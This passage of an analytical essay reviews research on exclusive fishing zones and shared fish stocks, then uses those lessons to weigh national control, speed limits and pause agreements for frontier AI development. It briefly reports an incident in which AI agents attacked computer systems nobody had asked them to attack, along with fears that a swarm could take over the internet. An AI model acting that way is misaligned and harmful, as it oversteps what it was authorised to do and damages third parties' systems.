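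Ten of the 178 stretches of boundary accounted for 97% of the total effect. They belong to eight countries and territories: Peru, Argentina, the Falkland Islands, Canada, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Norway and the Marshall Islands. Another 56 had small effects and 112 had none. Of those 112, 29 had almost no foreign fishing on either side, and 83 had slightly more inside the boundary than outside.

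The effect was largest where plankton growth, a rough sign of good fishing, was highest. Englander suggests this is because governments pay for patrols where there are enough fish to justify the cost. This is plausible, but the effect is measured in hours of fishing, so a boundary with little fishing nearby adds little to the total even if every ship respects it. Some of the 97% reflects where foreign fleets gather, such as off Argentina.

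Ships without working trackers could make the zones look better protected than they are. If a crew switches off its transponder before crossing into a zone, the data omit its fishing there. Englander mapped where signals disappeared and concluded that the missing signals did not explain the result.

Satellite images are a better check because they detect the bright lamps some ships use at night, even when the ships' transponders are off. In 2017 the number of lit ships was 75% lower just inside the line, the same as the drop in total fishing in the tracking data. But the images mostly show squid ships, and they don't show whether a ship had permission to fish. A trawler working without bright lamps or a transponder would appear in neither dataset.

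Small boats without trackers matter little 200 miles from land but a great deal near the coast, which Englander did not study. A government could deter ships at the edge of its zone and still have trawlers poaching on its canoe fishers' grounds. Unpublished licences can instead make a zone look worse protected than it is, because a foreign ship with a private contract, like many off West Africa, could be counted as unauthorised.

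The 81% also does not measure a drop in total fishing. If 50 ships fished on each side of the line and 34 moved from inside to just outside, 16 would be inside and 84 outside. Fishing would then be 81% lower inside than outside, although all 100 ships would still be fishing. Englander tested for movement near the line and found that it did not explain the result. But such a test cannot show how many ships would have fished much deeper inside Argentina's zone if allowed.

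Crews also gather around lines that a government draws inside its own zone. Peru closes small areas for three to five days when boats there report catching many young anchoveta. Englander studied 410 of these closures made between 2017 and 2019 and estimated that they increased the catch of young fish by 50%. Other crews learned from the announcements where anchoveta were plentiful, and they fished there before the closure began, just outside the area while it was closed, and inside it once it reopened. The increase would have been larger without Peru's limit on the total catch.

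### Stocks with several owners

The difference between shared and unshared stocks is easier to measure than the effect of the zones. Liu and Molina (2021), in *The Persistent Transboundary Problem in Marine Natural Resource Management*, compared 213 stocks from 1990 to 2018. These stocks together supplied about 47% of the world's catch. Liu and Molina mapped each stock's range and counted a country as an owner if its zone contained more than a minimum share of that range, trying minimums from zero to 25%.

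Each stock's score is its size divided by the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Shared stocks scored 0.26 to 0.48 lower than unshared ones, after allowing for region, biology and type of management. In the earlier worked example, the score is 1.2 with one owner, 0.93 with two and 0.72 with four, so sharing lowers it by 0.27 and 0.48. The close match is partly luck, because the gaps in the model depend on what a boat costs to run.

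Each additional country sharing a stock made it smaller on average. Stocks divided more unevenly were in better condition, because a country with most of the fish bears most of the damage from overfishing them. Liu and Molina measured unevenness by squaring each country's share of the stock's range and adding the squares, so an even split between two countries scores 0.5 and a 90–10 split scores 0.82.

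All 213 stocks had regular scientific assessments and had been under rights-based management, such as individual quotas, at some point, so the gap does not just reflect a contrast between well-run national fisheries and neglected international ones. It may be wider among stocks that nobody assesses.

But the result depends heavily on Europe. Most of the shared stocks came from the Northeast Atlantic, except under the loosest definitions of sharing. Liu and Molina calculated that the sea would hold 4 to 17 million tonnes more fish if sharing did no harm, and ten stocks, mostly European, account for about 95% of that gain. They controlled for region, but that could not make up for the shortage of shared stocks elsewhere. Their evidence that sharing pushes stocks below the level of maximum yield is less consistent than their evidence that it makes them smaller. They name the cod shared by Norway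 and Russia and many tuna stocks as exceptions.

An earlier test used cruder data on a wider range of fisheries. *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries* (McWhinnie 2007; journal version 2009) draws on the FAO's grades for 208 stocks in 1994 and 2002, which run from underexploited to depleted. Each stock was caught in the waters of one to 28 countries. Stocks caught in more countries' waters were more likely to be fully exploited, overexploited or depleted, after allowing for price, biology and the countries' wealth and stability.

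The pattern is hard to see without those adjustments. In 1994 the overexploited stocks had an average of 12.0 countries each, the moderately exploited ones 11.6 and the depleted ones only 7.6. McWhinnie also treated each species in a large ocean region as one stock, which would combine Iceland's cod with the cod in the Barents Sea.

McWhinnie disagrees with Liu and Molina about whether countries with a small share of a fish stock do harm. McWhinnie found that sharing did harm whether boats caught the fish in large or small parts of a country's waters, and concluded that access to a stock is enough to cause harm. Liu and Molina found no consistent effect when they counted countries with less than 5% of a stock's range. Their maps of individual stocks are better suited to the question. Still, a country whose zone usually holds few fish can do great damage if the stock gathers there to spawn.

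Salenius (2021), in *Essays on International Fisheries Management*, repeated the test on almost 1,300 stocks that live partly on the high seas. The more countries fished a stock, the more likely it was to be overexploited or to have collapsed. Most of these classifications come from catch records, which can make a stock look depleted when boats have merely stopped fishing it. But a smaller sample with direct estimates of the fish population gave a similar result.

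Salenius also compared 87 species managed by RFMOs with other international stocks between 1950 and 2014, and found tentative evidence that the organisations made a collapse less likely, though the effect varied widely between them. The thesis's Icelandic summary, which describes a different method and a larger set of species, reports no such evidence. The benefit of RFMOs is therefore much less certain than the harm from sharing.

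### Why the world total kept getting worse

The share of the world's fish stocks that are overfished has risen since the 1970s, which looks puzzling if secure ownership reduces fishing. According to FAO figures that McWhinnie cites, the share fished beyond the maximum sustainable yield rose from 10% in the early 1970s to 30% by the late 1990s. The FAO's 2025 review, which covered 2,570 stocks, classed 35.5% as overfished. In its 2026 report, the share at sustainable levels fell from 64.5% to 62.4%, according to MSC (2026), a body that sets a standard for well-managed fisheries. The FAO changed its method and added stocks for that report, so the latest drop may not be real.

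The sustainable share is higher when measured by tonnage. Farming News' *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks* reports that 77.2% of landings in the 2025 review came from sustainable stocks. Aqua Culture Asia Pacific's *SOFIA 2026* reports that the world's wild catch, including fish from lakes and rivers, has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s.

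These figures don't show what would have happened without the zones. Suppose boats were fishing a stock at 70% of the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and better equipment would have doubled that to 140%. If secure ownership cuts fishing by 28%, the rate would be about 101%. The stock would move from the sustainable group to the overfished one, but it would be in far better condition than under open access. The doubling in this example is small compared with the growth in the world fleet's fishing power in the 1970s and 1980s.

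Some of the decline would probably also have happened under any law. The FAO counts lightly fished stocks as sustainable, and many of the world's stocks were lightly fished in the early 1970s. That group was bound to shrink as boats spread to new grounds and species. Zones did little to protect many of the shared and migratory stocks that are now in poor condition.

The world figure also combines regions with very different results, such as West Africa and the Pacific coast of North America. Atieno reports that Australia and New Zealand do as well as that coast, with more than 85% of stocks at sustainable levels. Countries in all of these regions have 200-mile zones, so the zones alone cannot explain the difference.

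The gap between well-managed fisheries and the rest is good evidence that management works, but not proof, because countries that manage fisheries well also tend to be rich and have fewer people who depend on fishing for food or work. Wyke, writing for MSC, takes the gap as proof. MSC has a stake in that conclusion because companies pay it royalties to put its label on fish from certified fisheries.

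The 2026 report's best results come from the Antarctic, where all assessed stocks are at sustainable levels, according to AgroSpectrum India. An international commission sets the catch limits in most of those waters, which lie largely outside national zones. Few boats fish there and costs are high, so other regions may not be able to match these results.

### The six cases compared

The table covers the main stock or stocks in each of the six cases.

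| Case | Owners | Did they limit their own boats? | What happened to the stock | Where the pressure went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic cod | One | Not effectively until the 1990s | Shrank, then recovered after deep quota cuts | Icelandic trawlers |
| Newfoundland cod and New England groundfish | One or two | Newfoundland's quotas were too high; New England dropped its quotas in 1982 | Collapsed; some stocks have partly recovered | Canadian and American boats |
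| Pollock in the central Bering Sea | Two, around a pocket of high seas | Partly; nobody limited the fleets outside | Collapsed and has not returned | Foreign ships just outside the zones |
| West African sardinella | Four | Weakly, while selling access to foreigners | Overfished | Licensed foreign ships and local fishmeal boats |
| Northeast Atlantic mackerel | Six, plus Russian boats on the high seas | Each set a quota, but the quotas added up to too much | Fell below the danger level, then rose slightly above it | The owners' own fleets |
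| Pacific skipjack tuna | More than a dozen, eight of them acting together | The eight share a limit on fishing days | Healthy, helped by fast breeding | Island-based ships and, in part, the high seas |

The number of owners predicts the outcome less well in these six fisheries than in the large datasets. Northern cod had one main owner and collapsed, while skipjack have more than a dozen and are in good condition. This does not contradict the averages, because six well-known fisheries are not a random sample and disasters attract more attention than successes. But it does show that the outcome can depend a lot on how owners use their control.

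Most of the boats in the last column were fishing legally. Better patrols would have helped off West Africa, but they would not have saved northern cod or the Bering Sea's pollock, because the legal catch was already too large.

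## What the fishing zones suggest about national control of AI

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are also in a race. A company that spends months testing a model for dangers can lose customers to rivals that don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks worse. One possible remedy, much like an exclusive economic zone, is for a national government to take binding authority over every frontier developer on its territory by licensing the companies, approving each model before release, or owning the companies outright.

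Few writers have compared this remedy with fishing zones, so the parallels with particular fisheries that follow are inferences.

### Three American bills and a Chinese export rule

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for licences for powerful models in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the federal government later came to worry that regulation would hold AI back and opposed the American states that tried to regulate frontier models.

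By December 2026 members of Congress had returned to the idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. It would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.

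Internal use matters because companies now use their newest models to help build the next ones. A rule that covers only release would let a company use an unreleased dangerous model to speed up its research. Iceland left a similar gap when it limited each trawler's fishing days but not the number of trawlers.

China has controlled some AI exports since 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. This kind of rule lets the government decide what leaves the country without slowing developers at home, much as a coastal state might license fish exports without limiting the catch.

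### What one authority could do

A company that delays a model on its own bears all the losses from the delay, while a national rule makes its domestic rivals wait too. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing among themselves to hold back their products, and Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should police itself by deciding what pace of development is safe, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. New England's fisheries somewhat support this objection, since people there who made their living from fish helped vote out the quotas.

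Governments might also bargain with one another more easily than companies do, because very few governments would need to agree. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the leading developers, are all American. Chinese companies make the strongest models that anyone can download. Figures on computing power are incomplete, but in 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%.

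Two governments could therefore cover most frontier development. In the earlier worked example, two states sharing a fish stock lost little of the possible profit, while ten lost two thirds of it. If AI worked the same way, moving decisions from a dozen companies to two governments would help a good deal even without a treaty. But the example assumes that each state restrains its own boats and suffers much of the damage when it doesn't.

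### Governments that want more AI

Canada and the United States used their new fishing zones to build up their own fleets. A government with authority over AI developers would have at least as much reason to favour them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* observes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems because their security depends on such systems. Even Amodei, who wants slower progress, insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A regulator that shares this worry will find it hard to refuse a leading company a licence.

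Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the government would both set the safety standards and decide whether to block a model. The Law of the Sea Convention gives coastal states similar freedom by letting them set their own catch limits. American fisheries councils, by contrast, can no longer set catch limits above the level their scientists recommend. A comparable AI law would forbid the regulator from licensing a model that independent evaluators had judged unsafe.

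The timing of the act could also weaken it. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Amodei's first essay describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

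Delay also makes limits politically harder to impose. Iceland had about a hundred modern trawlers by the time it introduced cod quotas, and their owners and people in their home ports expected them to keep fishing. Companies that build data centres while a law is pending will likewise press the regulator to let them use the machines.

### Downloaded models, foreign data centres and diverted chips

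A national licence does not bind developers in other countries or people who already have a copy of a model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one. The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months.

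Suppose Chinese open-weight models are three months behind, and the United States delays each of its companies' releases by three months. If the Chinese developers keep up their pace, their models will match the best licensed American ones, and users can switch. But those developers may rely partly on the American companies, by learning from their published methods or training on their models' answers. If so, the delay will slow the Chinese developers too. Even a three-month lead is useful, because it gives people time to fix the software flaws a new model can find, before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards.

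Developers could also move, since a company can put a data centre in any country with enough electricity and chips, whereas ships at Argentina's Mile 201 have to stay where the squid are. A government hoping for investment might offer looser rules, as some countries offer shipowners a flag and little supervision. But a large data centre takes years to plan and build, and it is much harder to hide than a ship with its transponder off.

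Governments can also control AI through the supply of advanced chips, though imperfectly. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had not known about the diversion.

Counting chips may also reveal less than it used to. Developers once improved models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that most new laws assumed this would continue, although companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A regulator that watched only for very large pretraining runs could miss improvements made by these other methods.

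### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

If each government controlled its own developers, the governments could still race each other, as the owners of the mackerel stock have. The United States and China have cooperated in a few small ways. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed this in his second essay.

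China had already called for AI to stay under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. But neither the 2024 agreement nor the hotline limits how capable either country's models may become, or lets either government check the other's models.

A channel for the United States and China to exchange reports of AI accidents could still be a useful start. The states that fish for mackerel disagree over their shares of the catch, but one scientific body estimates the size of the stock for all of them. The United States and China have no shared estimate of how dangerous their models are, and the reports might help them build one.

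Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. These aims may conflict. Norway and Russia have maintained their cod agreement partly because each country's waters hold fish that the other needs. Export controls are meant to keep China behind, which gives it less reason to accept a limit that would preserve the gap. Relaxing the controls would give China something to lose if it broke an agreement, but it would also supply chips that could speed up the race.

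### Why restraint pays less in AI than at sea

A country that catches fewer of its own cod has more cod a few years later. Delaying an AI model builds up no similar reserve for a government to use later, and foreign companies may take the model's customers in the meantime.

Safety research is the nearest equivalent. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show how dangerous AI might behave. He thinks current models provide plenty of this evidence, and argues that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he hopes companies will publish their safety methods so that others adopt them. A country that never slowed down could then use the results too, whereas the owner of a lobster ground keeps the benefit of fishing it less.

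AI developers also don't deplete anything the way fishing boats do. When one boat lands a cod, the others can't catch it, but copying a model leaves the original intact. If AI companies use up anything, it is the time available to check each model before a stronger one arrives.

Being first may also matter much more in AI than in fishing. A fleet that reaches a fishing ground second still catches fish, usually at some profit if the ground is not too crowded. The first country to build a vastly more capable AI system might gain a military or economic lead that nobody else could overcome, and a government that believes this will accept large risks to be first.

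National ownership works best for species that stay off one coast, such as lobsters, because the country that overfishes them suffers for it. Frontier AI is more like mackerel, which swim between countries' zones, because a model licensed in one country could help someone attack computers or spread a disease in any other. Countries share that risk however firmly each one controls its own companies.

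### When a shared danger makes restraint pay

A danger that threatens every country can also give each one a selfish reason to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this by modelling two states that are developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses to make its system safe. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states equally.

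Take two equally capable states and a prize that goes entirely to the winner. In one version of the model, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Suppose losing control would be twice as bad as winning is good. The formulas then give a state these average payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| This state races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

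Each state does better by doing what its rival does, whether that is pausing or racing. A joint pause and a race can both last, and which one the states reach depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. If a disaster were only as bad as winning is good, a state that raced alone would get 0.57, more than the 0.50 from a joint pause, so both would race.

The next table, calculated from the same formulas, shows how bad losing control must be before a state pauses. The figures are multiples of the value of winning safely.

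| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, loser gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, racing raises the chance of winning only to 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | always | 1.0 |
| The leader's rival | 3.7 | 16.8 |

A country with a big lead in AI can easily pause, but its rival will then keep racing unless it fears disaster far more than an evenly matched rival would. Export controls that widen the American lead could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

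The model may overstate the benefit of pausing, because it assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that one state still wins the prize safely afterwards. The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. At 5%, the first figure in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single actor making one choice, although politicians facing an election may not do what is best for the country in the long run. They also expect a pause to become harder as more states join the race, which agrees with the evidence from shared fish stocks.

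The paper argues that governments are moving towards the conditions for a pause, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. CSIS describes a less steady trend, in which international AI meetings turned from safety to investment and adoption before newer AI models revived concern. The paper's model is more convincing as an explanation of how fear could change a government's choice than as a forecast that fear will change it.

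### A limit as simple as 200 miles

The 200-mile limit worked even though the figure came from a misread map, so a numerical limit on AI might not need a much better scientific basis. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed at the end of November 2026 that AI companies agree on such a limit. The limit would rise over time, but a company could pass each threshold only after showing it had adequate safeguards.

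Their suggested measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If better training raises the probability to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement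 learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, so a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of that stage.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train its models, much as Canadian boatbuilders found ways around limits on boat size.

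A perplexity limit would also be harder to enforce than a boundary at sea. A patrol crew can check which side of the 200-mile line a trawler is on, but an outsider can't measure the loss of an unreleased model without the company's help. Coastal states also had a reason to claim 200 miles, because the zone gave them fish. An AI limit gives a country some protection from its own developers' mistakes, but any other benefit depends on other countries complying, so in this respect it is more like a catch limit on a shared stock than a zone.

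Because the limit is supposed to rise, companies or governments would have to keep negotiating over it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh if companies really must prove their safeguards first. But each round of talks would give every party another chance to ask for more, and the 200-mile line was useful partly because states could stop arguing about it.

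A waiting period might be simpler. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each generation and cannot start without the previous one. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8%, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by half. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the company could complete about eight generations a year with the 14-day wait and about three with the 90-day wait. A fixed wait therefore restrains a company more as its research speeds up, which is when Amodei thinks restraint matters most.

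Inspectors could check how many days a company had waited to use a new AI model more easily than they could measure the model's capabilities. The Pacific island states limited fishing days instead of tonnes of tuna for a similar reason. But better ships can catch more in a day, and an AI company could similarly keep using its old model during the wait or run more copies of the new one afterwards. Inspectors would also need access inside the company to know when the new model was ready and which model its staff were using. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which would make such checks possible there.

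### Rules made by developers and users

Community management is an alternative to both national control and a free-for-all. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Elinor Ostrom's work to the data, computing power, models, evaluations and energy that AI depends on. Communities already manage some of these resources. Data cooperatives let their members decide how others may use their information, and the BigScience project trained openly licensed language models on publicly funded supercomputers.

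Ostrom found that lasting commons tend to have clear membership, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. Frontier developers meet some of these conditions, because they are few and watch one another closely, like lobster harvesters who share a harbour. Outside evaluators could do the monitoring. But the companies have no agreed penalties for cheating, and competition law restricts what they may agree on. Ostrom's list also includes a government that lets users make their own rules, so even self-government by the companies would need some help from the state.

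Her principles also call for most of the people affected by the rules to have a say in them. Lobster harvesters who set bad rules mainly hurt themselves and their neighbours, while a club of AI companies would be setting the level of risk for everyone else. Public representatives could join such a club, but if they could overrule the companies, the club would start to resemble a regulator.

The projects that Garrido-Merchán describes mostly aim to widen access to AI, not to slow its development. An open-weight model that anyone may run for any purpose is open access in the sense used for fisheries, because it has no membership to enforce. Garrido-Merchán names free-riding and the shortage of computing power among the main obstacles to a commons. That shortage also limits how much these projects can influence the AI race, because the largest computing clusters belong to companies and governments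 that have not joined them.
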